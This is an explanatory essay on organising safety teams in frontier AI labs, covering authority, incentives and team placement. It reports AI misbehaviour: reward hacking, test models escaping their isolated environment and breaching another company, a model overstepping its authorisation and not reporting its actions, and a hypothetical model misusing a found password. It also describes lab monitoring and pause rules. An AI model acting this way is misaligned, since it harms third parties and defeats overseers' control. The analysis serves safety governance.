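# Organising safety teams in frontier AI labs: authority, coordination and careers

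## Safety teams, capability teams and the ways they depend on each other

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their capability teams mainly work to improve models or ship them as products, while their safety teams mainly work to find, measure or reduce the harm models could do. The two groups share computing power, engineers and launch dates. If a capability team hands over a new model late, the safety team may not have time to find a serious fault, and a fault found late can set the capability team's work back by months.

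About 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May 2026, according to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the company's board. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reported the figure from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter described separate groups for guardrails and evaluations, severe risks (which OpenAI calls "preparedness"), alignment, the written rules of model behaviour, and investigations. Labs can divide the work differently, but it falls into roughly four kinds.

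### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend and stay responsive to human control. Some of this work is long-term science, and some is applied directly in training. For example, in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model earns a numerical reward for good results, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and alignment researchers look for rewards that are harder to exploit.

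Dangerous-capability testers measure what serious harm a model could do if misused or acting on its own. They test, for instance, whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon or could break into well-defended computers without human help. They compare the results with thresholds that the lab set in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

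Product safeguards staff protect models in use by training them to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous questions or answers), limiting access and investigating misuse. Governance staff write the lab's rules on which test results call for which protections, collect evidence for decisions and advise the executives who make them.

Under its framework, OpenAI tests a covered model before deployment, does not deploy it if the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, and records why it considers the risk acceptable. On paper, a bad test result, an unfinished safeguard or a missing justification can therefore delay a launch. Much alignment research is not required for a launch, so its researchers probably have less leverage when they ask for computing power. This has begun to change at OpenAI, which wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of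 cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### One model from plan to release

Astra, a family of models OpenAI developed in 2026, is a good case to follow because OpenAI itself described several of the interruptions.

A capability team first draws up a training plan that sets the model's size, its training data, the tasks it will practise and the computing power for the run. The safety team mostly needs information at this point, since some design choices are hard to reverse later. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer (the "chain of thought"), and safety staff check that text for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. A new design can make the text less informative. Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier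 models are becoming harder to monitor. The three are safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. Tomek Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability that had already happened in Astra-class models.

The capability team, in turn, needs to know early which protections a run will require. Otherwise it may reserve hardware for a run that cannot start. In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while staff trained and tested models at smaller scale to see how they behaved. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a step of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns patterns from data, to strengthen safety.

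Once training starts, safety and capability teams compete mainly for computing power. OpenAI runs detectors over every piece of text a model generates in its riskier runs and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model uses to produce the monitored output. A run that uses 10,000 chip-hours on output would therefore need about 2,000 more for the monitors. If the lab has no spare chips, it has to take those hours from experiments.

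Monitoring also takes engineers' time. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Safety staff would struggle to tell on their own, because the people who built the run know best how it normally behaves. The capability team also benefits from monitoring, because a model that cheats on its rewards is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

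Dangerous-capability tests require time and access to the model itself, preferably to several versions during training. Testers also need the capability team's skill, since a model may fail a test only because somebody prompted it badly or gave it poor tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The capability team, in turn, waits for the results, which can disrupt its work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company does not plan to release it. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later,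 a significant number of Astra workloads remained on pause while engineers moved them to more secure systems, prioritising safety and alignment work. The test result had evidently stopped some safety experiments as well, and their researchers needed engineers to get them running again.

Lab staff often use a model before the public can, for coding and for research on the next model. Models can cause harm at this stage. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Safety staff need logs of what a model did and a way to interrupt it, while capability staff want quick and broad access. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all runs in which models used tools, and in August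 it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

Before release, the capability team needs finished safeguards, a decision, and test results from the safety team for the system card, the public report on a model's tests and protections that a lab issues at launch. The safety team needs the final version early enough to test it, because a last round of training can change how a model behaves. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers had voiced security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task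 becomes difficult. The model had improved on laziness. Customers presumably want a model that persists, but the same persistence can lead it to overstep its permissions. A safety team can therefore hardly correct the overstepping without affecting the persistence, and it needs the people who run the training to make the change. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

### Integration and independence

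Integration means safety and capability staff plan, work and decide together from the start of a project. Independence means safety staff can reach and report a judgement without risk from the people whose work they judge. A lab has reason to want both, but it cannot simply combine them, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a lab is training a model for long office tasks, and in some runs the model uses, without authorisation, a password it found in a file. A tester on the training team has read the logs since the first week, so she spots the behaviour early. She traces it to a practice task that rewards finishing at any cost, and the engineers change the reward. Two months later, somebody has to judge whether the change worked. The tester's judgement could be biased because she helped design the change, her manager has promised the launch date, and her colleagues would remember if she delayed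 them.

If the tester instead worked in a separate department under a different executive, she could report that the change failed without being penalised. But she would first see the model two weeks before launch. She would not know about the practice task, so she could report only that the model sometimes misuses passwords, and by then nobody would have time to retrain it.

Safety staff who help build a model are less independent when they judge it, because they are partly judging their own work. Independent review can also make collaboration harder, since engineers have a reason to share fewer unfinished results if those results might be used as evidence against their launch. A lab can place some safety staff inside the training team and have others judge from outside, but the outside judges will still rely on the insiders for much of what they know.

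Much of the choice concerns the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026, and that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is an argument for integration, but whether a tester in such a reporting line can also contradict the research side depends on how her managers respond when she tries.

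Stop authority is the recognised right to delay or halt a training run, internal use or a launch. It differs from the right to give advice. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. Stop authority can also be very narrow. The 30-minute rule lets on-call staff pause one activity but gives them no say over a launch.

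A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Some have since changed. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the version METR examined. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

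### What outsiders can and cannot see

Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to get, but they give little detail on the questions that matter for organisational design. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A young industry would score badly on such criteria in any case. Their more telling finding is that most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that readers cannot tell who has the final decision or a veto. They also caution that written commitments may not match practice. System cards add detail on individual models, but the lab decides what goes into them.

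Journalists fill some of the gap with internal memos and unnamed sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people. Such reporting reveals disagreements that no framework records, though readers cannot check how typical the sources are. Even simple facts about structure can be disputed. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams shared the preparedness work, yet Kolter's testimony in May 2026 referred to a preparedness team. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. Both could be partly true, since a company can keep a team's name while moving its people or its duties.

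Courts can bring out facts that a lab would otherwise keep confidential. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025). Six months later, he said at the trial that the committee had formally delayed a model, as Lopatto and Field reported. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified at the same trial that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* (2026). Testimony is slanted, because each side calls the witnesses who help its case. Letters from former staff need similar care. Korbak and colleagues describe unclear rules on working with outside safety organisations and say that they followed the norms of the time, but they are giving their side of a dispute over their own dismissal.

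A lawsuit and heavy press attention have made OpenAI far more visible than its competitors. The large number of known conflicts at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that other labs have fewer.

Pay and promotion are the hardest matters to observe. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of about $550,000. Such figures are rarely public, and one salary does not show how bonuses depend on launches, which achievements count towards promotion, or whether a researcher who delayed a model did worse at the next review. Labs keep most of the records needed to answer those questions private.

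## How pay and promotion affect cooperation between teams

The way a frontier lab rewards its staff can discourage them from helping other teams, even if its leaders often praise teamwork. Suppose a capability engineer has a spare hour and can either speed up his own training run or help the testers build better tools for a dangerous-capability test. His manager will see the faster run at the next review. Helping would improve the testers' results, but he gets no credit for it unless somebody tells his manager. Next time, he will probably work on his own run.

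Economists developed much of the theory behind pay and promotion choices around 1990, and researchers later tested parts of it on factory workers, fruit pickers and students. AI researchers differ from these groups because many own a stake in their company and their work is hard to measure, so a lab would need to adjust some of the findings before relying on them.

### Work that reviewers can measure and work they can't

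When a school pays teachers by test scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on other skills, such as creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions her case and gives a general model of the problem.

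In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks that she finds equally tiring. The employer can measure the results of one task, perhaps imprecisely, but not those of the other. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. Unlike most economists before them, Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do that much without a bonus. Within that amount of work, the worker doesn't mind which task she does, so she divides her time as the employer asks.

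With a bonus for the measured task, an hour on that task earns the employee extra money and an hour on the other earns none, so she moves all her time to the measured task. She also works longer, but that is little use if the neglected task was essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but cannot easily measure his attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing to the owner without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

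Most real cases are less extreme, because people get tired of one task or find that one task helps with the other. Leaving risk aside, the model then gives a simple rule:

best bonus per unit of measured work = B₁ − d × B₂

The best bonus for a unit of measured work is its value to the employer minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose a lab values another unit of progress on a training run at 10 and another unit of careful log-reading at 16. If each unit of progress displaces half a unit of log-reading, the best bonus is 10 − 8 = 2. A lab that ignored log-reading would set it at 10. But if engineers who push harder on a run also read its logs more closely, so that each unit of progress adds a quarter of a unit of log-reading, the best bonus is 10 + 4 = 14. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the bonus should be smaller in either case, because her pay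 would depend partly on luck.

Two patterns in American business fit the model. Electronics manufacturers tended to sell through their own employees rather than independent representatives when an individual's sales were hard to measure. And when Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. The restaurants were very similar except that a franchisee kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business, so she has a reason to look after it as well as to sell, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down. But other theories could also explain these patterns, and Holmstrom and Milgrom knew of both patterns when they published the model.

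The field experiment in *For love or money?* is a more direct test, because the experimenters measured every dimension of effort without telling the workers. The workers responded to both performance pay and gifts largely as theory predicts. But when the employer paid them more than the market wage as a gift, they responded with more of the effort it could see and less of the effort it couldn't. A lab that replaces bonuses with high salaries may therefore still get too little unmeasured work.

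Labs can measure launches and benchmark scores (results on standard tests of ability) more easily than an engineer's care in reading logs. Within a safety team, a manager can likewise count the tests a researcher completed but can hardly tell whether those tests would have revealed a danger that nobody expected. If promotion depends on the count, researchers have a reason to repeat familiar tests.

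One remedy is to put the two kinds of work in separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers with many small tasks and conclude that each task should be the responsibility of only one worker. One worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should do those that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives. This is an argument for a separate safety department on fixed salaries. But the model leaves out any advantage in having one person do related tasks. For example, a tester who has followed a training run from its first week knows where to look for faults.

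Another remedy is to restrict the competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain many bureaucratic rules this way: an employer who can't measure and reward the work it wants can still forbid activities that draw people away from it. A lab may not be able to measure how carefully a reviewer checks a model, but it can forbid a launch before the review ends. This rule protects time for the review but doesn't ensure that the reviewer uses it well.

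### What an hour of help is worth

Giving teams separate jobs works best when each team can do its job alone. Safety and capability teams often can't, so a lab also has to consider whether helping the other team improves or harms a person's pay and chances of promotion.

In a simple example, two teams each have 40 hours a week. An hour of a team's own work adds 1 unit to its output. An hour of help adds 1.5 units to the other team's output, because the helpers know something that the other team would take longer to find out. Each team can give up to 10 hours of such help. Without help, each team produces 40 units, for a total of 80. If each gives 10 hours, each produces 30 units from its own work and gains 15 from the other's help, so the total rises to 90.

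Both teams gain when they help each other, but neither will help if pay and promotion depend only on a team's own output. Each hour of help reduces the helping team's output by 1 unit, whatever the other team does. If one team gives 10 hours of help and receives none, it ends up with 30 units instead of 40, while the other team ends up with 55.

If a person's reward is her own team's output plus w times the other team's, moving an hour from her own work to helping the other team lowers her reward by 1 and raises it by 1.5w. She therefore gains from helping only when w is greater than 2/3.

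| What the reward depends on | w | Helper's gain or loss from one hour of help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own output minus the other team's | −1 | −2.5 |
| Own output minus half the other team's | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| Own output only | 0 | −1 |
| Own output plus half the other team's | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Own output plus two thirds of the other team's | 2/3 | 0 |
| Output of both teams equally | 1 | +0.5 |

With a relative reward, the weight on the other team's output, w, is negative. Helping then lowers the helper's reward both by reducing her own output and by raising the output the lab compares it with. At w = −1, even mutual help leaves the teams' rewards unchanged. Each team would produce 45 instead of 40, but the difference between them would still be zero.

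The threshold for w is 1 divided by the output that an hour of help adds, so it is lower when the help is more useful. If an hour of an engineer's help saves the testers three hours, w needs to be only a little above 1/3. If it saves them 66 minutes, w has to be above 0.9. If it saves them less than an hour, the engineer should stick to his own work, and a reward that makes him help would waste time.

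Labs don't write down a value of w, but a lab could estimate its own by asking the people who decide on promotions to compare two hypothetical candidates. The first produced 40 units for her own team and nothing for anyone else, while the second produced 30 for her own team and added 15 to another team's results. If the panel prefers the first, its w is below 2/3, regardless of the promotion guidelines. The lab could then test this answer against real cases by checking whether recent promotion files mention help to other teams and whether the people who helped most advanced more slowly.

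Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations*, studied a more general version of the problem, in which each person chooses how hard to work on their own task and how much to help others. He showed that, depending on the circumstances, an employer does best with either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork, rather than with a small amount of help between workers.

The example above suggests one reason. If a lab raises w from 0 to 0.3, nobody helps, because the helper still loses more than they gain from an hour of helping. But everyone's pay now depends partly on another team's luck, and people who dislike risk will want compensation for that, so the lab pays more and gets no help in return. A review in which "collaboration" counts for 5% of the mark could easily have this fault. A lab would do better to reward help enough to change what people do, or to divide the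 work so that teams need little help from each other.

### Contests for promotion

Promotion usually depends on relative performance. If four researchers want one post as research lead, each needs to do better than the other three. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that for workers who don't mind risk, pay by rank can produce the same efficient level of effort as pay by individual output. Ranking people is also often easier than measuring their output, because a manager may know who did better without knowing by how much.

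The argument is weaker when contestants can affect each other's work. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that contestants gain from being uncooperative, especially when the winner's pay is far above the loser's. A wider gap discourages people from helping, because help improves a rival's position, and it can make sabotage worthwhile. Lazear therefore concluded that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient among the people an employer compares with each other. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* extends the theory to show that if an employer commits to paying all members of a team the same, they no longer have a reason to undermine each other to obtain a better pay scheme. But a smaller prize also gives people less reason to work hard, and the most productive may resent equal pay.

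Drago and Garvey (1998), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, tested Lazear's prediction on Australian workers. They found that where promotion incentives were strong, people helped less and put more effort into their own work. The following figures come from their 1993 draft, and some may have changed before publication. A 1988 survey went to 2,066 employees at 23 workplaces, mostly in manufacturing, and 839 gave usable answers. The main analysis covered 723 people in 82 workgroups. To measure help, Drago and Garvey asked how often fellow workers refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery. Of the 723, 405 answered "never", and 63 answered "frequently" or "very frequently".

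The researchers couldn't observe the prize for promotion directly, so they estimated it from wages. For each workgroup, they calculated how much more some members earned than people with similar schooling, experience and occupations, and how many members earned this premium. They also recorded whether the group met often with its supervisor to discuss targets, since a supervisor who knows the group well can give members credit for helping each other.

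In groups whose members averaged more than seven years of service, people helped each other less where prizes were larger. When the expected prize rose from about $30 to $63 a week, the estimated probability that colleagues never refused to lend their tools fell from 51.5% to 41.6%. Frequent meetings with a supervisor weakened the effect, and a wide variety of tasks strengthened it. When the estimate accounted for both, the probability fell only to 47.3%. People also missed work less often where prizes were larger, which suggests that the prizes raised individual effort.

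Lending tools is an unusually narrow measure of help, but it is close to sharing computing power, which safety and capability teams both need and quarrel over. A bigger weakness is the estimate of the prize, because some of the unexplained pay may reflect ability rather than promotion. Firms that depend on help may also choose smaller prizes, as Drago and Garvey acknowledge, so part of the relation could run from help to pay. Still, the negative effect of prizes on help remained when they allowed for differences between workplaces in the full sample.

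Their model also shows what can be done about the problem without abolishing promotion. An extra unit of help changes the helper's expected reward by

g + p × (s − 1)

where p is the strength of the promotion incentive, g is the share of company output that goes to each worker, and s is how well the firm attributes help. At s = 0 the person who received the help gets all the credit, and at s = 2 the helper gets it all. Take p as 10 and g as zero. At s = 0.5 a unit of help costs the helper 5, and at s = 1.5 it earns her 5. The contest is equally strong in both cases, but the manager knows more in the second.

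Drago and Garvey mention William Whyte's 1956 study of General Electric's competitive training programme for managers, which concluded that trainees had to cooperate with one another, but do it better than their peers. A lab can try to make its staff compete at being cooperative by having promotion panels ask other teams whom they relied on. Some armed forces similarly make service outside one's own branch a condition of promotion. The panels need honest answers, but people who compete with each other have a reason to give dishonest ones.

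Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, examined that difficulty in an experiment with real work. According to their 2007 working paper, 160 students took part in 20 sessions of eight people each. For 30 minutes, they added names and addresses to letters, printed them, addressed envelopes by hand and put the letters in. Each participant then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a postal worker, who had no stake in the result, to judge the envelopes.

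Under a piece rate (a fixed payment per unit), students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the contest, the best of the eight also received $25, and only the supervisor's rating counted. In a second version of the contest, the ratings of all seven competitors counted as well. The averages per person were:

| | Piece rate | Contest judged by supervisor | Contest with peer ratings |
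|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted output according to peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The contest raised output when the supervisor alone decided who won. Each group of eight produced about 9.4 more good envelopes but received $25 on top of the piece rate, so each extra envelope cost about $3.67 instead of $1. Once the competitors' ratings counted, output fell below the level under piece rates. Students credited each other with about two fewer good envelopes than the postal worker did, and in nine cases a student reported that a competitor had produced nothing.

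Most of the fall in output came from students doing less work, before anybody had rated it. In the contest with peer ratings, only 60% expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 89% across the whole experiment. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for these expectations, the fall in output disappeared. They asked about expectations only at the end of the session, so some students who had done badly may have blamed the others in their answers. But the order of events makes it plausible that people worked less because they expected unfair treatment.

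A second laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, supports Lazear's point about pay gaps. Larger gaps increased both effort and sabotage. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions called it "sabotage". Communication between employer and workers could also reduce sabotage when they agreed on more equal prizes. How long people stay together may also matter. In an experiment by Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, participants who kept the same opponent chose sabotage less often than those who met new ones, but they also performed worse.

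Relative rewards can also increase cooperation between workers at the employer's expense. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) used a firm's personnel records to compare fruit pickers under two pay schemes. Under relative pay, a picker who worked harder reduced the others' pay, which didn't happen under piece rates. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates. Under relative pay, the pickers had held back because they partly took into account the harm to their colleagues. Researchers who know and like each other might respond similarly to a forced ranking, for instance by agreeing not to raise the standard too far.

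Contests discourage help mainly between people who compete with each other. If a tester and a training engineer are candidates for different posts, helping the engineer takes an hour of the tester's time but doesn't reduce her chance of promotion. A lab can therefore avoid some of the damage by not ranking people who need each other's help against one another. It should also check whether whole teams are competing. If executives divide next quarter's computing power by comparing the safety team's results with the capability team's, each team gains when the other does worse, even if none of their members compete for the same job. The team heads may then discourage help that their staff would gladly give.

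### Shared rewards and free-riding

An alternative to a contest is to pay people for what they achieve together. The main objection is free-riding, because someone who receives a small share of the total can work less and lose almost no pay. If 1,000 employees divide the value of their output equally, an employee who adds 1 unit of value receives 0.001 units.

Free-riding can reduce effort without making employees favour their own work over helping others. Suppose those 1,000 employees face the choice from the earlier example, where an hour of own work adds 1 unit to the total and an hour of help adds 1.5. Each employee receives 0.001 units for an hour of her own work and 0.0015 for an hour of help. She still earns more by helping, but both rewards are so small that she might as well do neither.

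Each person's share of the company's output is small enough for almost any individual reward to outweigh it. Suppose each person receives i for every unit of their own output and g for every unit the company produces. If an hour of their own work produces one unit, and an hour of help adds 1.5 units to someone else's output, then own work earns i + g per hour and help earns 1.5g. Helping therefore pays better only if g is more than twice i. If g is 0.001, an individual bonus worth more than 0.05% of a person's output makes helping unprofitable. A lab can therefore give everyone shares in the company, add a modest personal bonus, and end up with nearly the same incentives as if the shares didn't exist.

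Drago and Garvey found little evidence that shared rewards make workers help each other more. The model in their draft predicted more help where workers received company-wide bonuses or owned shares, but they found less and suspected that free-riding was the reason. In the published version, profit-sharing and piece rates seemed to have little effect on helping. The survey recorded only whether people took part in such schemes, not how much money was involved, so it couldn't distinguish small payments from large ones.

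The effect of pay on cooperation may depend on how long people work together. In the draft, piece rates went with more help in groups with long service, though a simple model would predict less. Drago and Garvey attribute this to people returning favours when they expect to work together for years. An engineer might spend an afternoon on a tester's problem because he will need her results next spring. Their model suggests that such favours cannot overcome a strong promotion contest, because the helper permanently falls behind a rival. A lab that often breaks up its teams would also lose some of this informal cooperation, and new bonuses might not replace it.

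Small groups reduce free-riding because each member's share of the reward is larger and the others can see who isn't working. A shared reward for the ten safety and capability staff who prepare one model will probably change their behaviour more than a company-wide bonus. But the lab has to choose carefully which result to reward. A bonus that depends only on launching the model on time will give the testers a reason to help the engineers without giving the engineers any new reason to help with the tests.

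### How researchers differ from the people in these studies

Shareholdings are the clearest difference between AI researchers and the workers in these studies. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of shares in a lab worth $500 billion, or one hundred-thousandth of the company. If helping the testers adds $1 million to the lab's value, her shares gain $10. If she instead spends the time on her own project and raises her chance of a $100,000 pay rise by one percentage point, she gains $1,000 a year on average. Her shares are worth far more than the pay rise, but they hardly affect what she does on an ordinary day.

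Large events can cost her a lot of money. A delay that reduces the lab's value by 2% costs her $100,000, and a disaster that reduces it by 10% costs her $500,000. Her shares therefore give her a reason to prevent disasters that would hurt the company, but also to dislike delays. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely she thinks a disaster is, and delays are much easier to see.

Shares also don't reflect the full harm to others. Suppose one of the invented lab's models causes $1 billion of damage to other people. If the lab had to pay for all of it, the lab would lose 0.2% of its value and the researcher would lose $10,000. Her loss could be much larger if customers left or the damage led to new regulation, but she would still lose money only to the extent that the harm reduced the company's value. Shares give safety and capability staff a common interest in that value, but it may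 not include what the safety team is trying to protect.

*Pay for Performance Incentives and Work Attitudes* (Drago, Estrin and Wooden, 1993) found in a survey of 565 Australian employees that company-level incentives were associated with greater commitment to the organisation. Incentives for individuals or small groups were associated with job satisfaction instead. Commitment could make people more willing to help colleagues in other teams, but it could also make a tester more reluctant to report something that would embarrass the company. A survey of attitudes can't show which effect is stronger.

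Many researchers care about their work for its own sake. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work without a bonus, and it makes fixed salaries more attractive. Their assumption that people don't mind which task they do is less realistic. A safety researcher may prefer developing a new theory of alignment to repeating a biological-weapons test, and a capability engineer may find documentation less interesting than most other work. If a lab removes its bonuses, people will choose how to spend their time based on what interests them and what builds their reputation outside the lab, since published results and successful models can lead to better offers from competitors. A lab can't reduce these outside rewards by narrowing its own pay scale, because they come from the job market.

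Friends can affect each other's productivity even when their pay isn't linked. In *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) combined one firm's productivity records with information on who was friends with whom. Workers were more productive beside friends who were more able than themselves, although one person's effort didn't affect another's pay. This suggests that seating safety and capability staff together can influence both groups. An engineer who likes the testers may take more care with their requests, but a tester with friends on the training team may adopt its pace and its view of what counts as a minor fault.

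The results on office politics are probably more relevant to labs because research is hard to measure. In the envelope experiment, students distorted ratings of quality more readily than counts. When peer ratings affected the prize, they marked down a competitor with the same output as themselves by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when their ratings affected nobody's pay, they marked such a competitor down by about 0.10. Envelopes can be counted, but most judgements of research concern quality, such as whether a result is new, a test was fair or a warning was justified. A competitor can give a harsh opinion on any of these without telling an obvious lie.

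The students, however, mostly didn't know each other and would never work together again. Researchers in an AI lab have reputations to protect, and some would accept a smaller bonus rather than mislead a colleague about a dangerous model. The size of the effects in these studies is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in an AI lab. The direction is more reliable, especially for promotion contests, where the workplace survey and the experiments found effects in the same direction.

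### Paying people who help and people who judge

All this assumes that a lab wants as much useful help between the teams as it can get, which is true for most safety staff but not for those who judge whether a model is ready.

The tester in the earlier example is rewarded for her own team's output plus w times the capability team's. Suppose she finds a fault, and reporting it would delay the launch, reduce the capability team's output by 20 units and earn her own team 5 units of credit. At w = 0.7, which was just enough to make helping worthwhile in that example, she would gain 5 and lose 14, so she would do better to keep quiet. At w = 0 she would gain 5. At w = −0.5 she would gain 15, with 10 of it coming from the delay itself, so she would benefit even from reporting faults that don't exist. She could be honest in all three cases, but her reward is unaffected by the harm to the capability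 team only at w = 0.

So a reward that encourages help also encourages leniency. A lab could avoid this by raising the credit for reporting a fault above 14 units, but then it would have to tell important faults from trivial ones, and the tester could profit by exaggerating. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate jobs by how easily an employer can measure them is more useful. Safety staff who work inside a training team can share in its results if those results include the faults they find and fix. Staff who judge the finished model need a salary that doesn't depend on the launch date or on the number of faults they report.

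Testers on a fixed salary still compete for promotion. If the executive responsible for the launch also decides which tester becomes a team lead, the capability team's success affects a tester's career, whatever her contract says. To remove this effect, the lab has to give the promotion decision to somebody who doesn't gain from the launch.

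## Choosing where safety teams sit in the organisation

Where a lab places its safety testers affects how much they risk by objecting to a launch, because their pay and promotion depend on the managers above them. It also affects when they first hear about a new model and how many other requests they have to handle. A lab can set up a separate safety division, embed safety staff in its capability teams, put safety and capability work under one research executive, or combine embedded staff with a separate unit that reviews finished models.

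### Four possible placements

A hypothetical lab has four models in development. Each model needs two safety staff in an ordinary week and eight in the weeks before its launch, when they test for dangerous capabilities, check the safeguards and write the system card. The pre-launch periods do not overlap.

With a separate division, the lab needs 14 safety staff: eight for the model about to launch and two for each of the other three. Their executive hasn't promised anyone a launch date, so they can report bad news fairly safely. But they don't attend the meetings where engineers choose training tasks and data, so they learn about many decisions late and second-hand. A failing division's findings will mostly lead to extra filters on a finished model and rarely to changes in training. It may also publish good research that no training team uses.

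Embedded staff can hear about a risky training task on the day somebody proposes it, when a short conversation may change it. But if every project had to handle its own launch, the lab would need 32 safety staff, and most would have too little to do between launches. It would probably hire fewer and ask engineers to help with the tests. Embedded staff are also the least independent, since the capability manager sets their tasks and usually has a large say in their promotion. Senior managers will struggle to notice failures, because a fault that everyone on a project agreed to ignore leaves no record. They can look for safety staff who spend the busiest weeks on general engineering, and for projects that treat the same behaviour differently, as when one team holds back a model that misuses passwords and another ships it.

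Safety staff can keep their own teams and managers while reporting to a research executive who also runs model development. She can move chips or engineers between safety and development in an afternoon, while two division heads would have to bargain or go to the chief executive. The 14 safety staff can still move between projects and borrow engineers when they are overloaded. They also hear about training plans earlier than a separate division would, at least through their executive. But their independence depends heavily on her, because she can settle disagreements that two separate departments would have taken to the chief executive, and the company will judge her partly on the models she delivers. If this goes wrong, the board will hear only agreed conclusions, and she will take chips from safety experiments whenever a training run falls behind.

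A lab could also combine the two arrangements, again with 14 people, by placing two safety staff in each project and six in a reviewing unit. A project's embedded staff and the reviewers together cover the launch weeks. The embedded staff get faults fixed early, while the reviewers answer to someone who doesn't gain from the launch. But embedded staff may hesitate to tell the reviewers something that embarrasses their project. The two groups may also repeat each other's tests, or each assume that the other has run them. In the worst case, the reviewers just approve what the embedded staff send them. A lab can detect this by counting how often the reviewers ran their own tests and how often they reached a different result.

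### The economics of joining and separating functions

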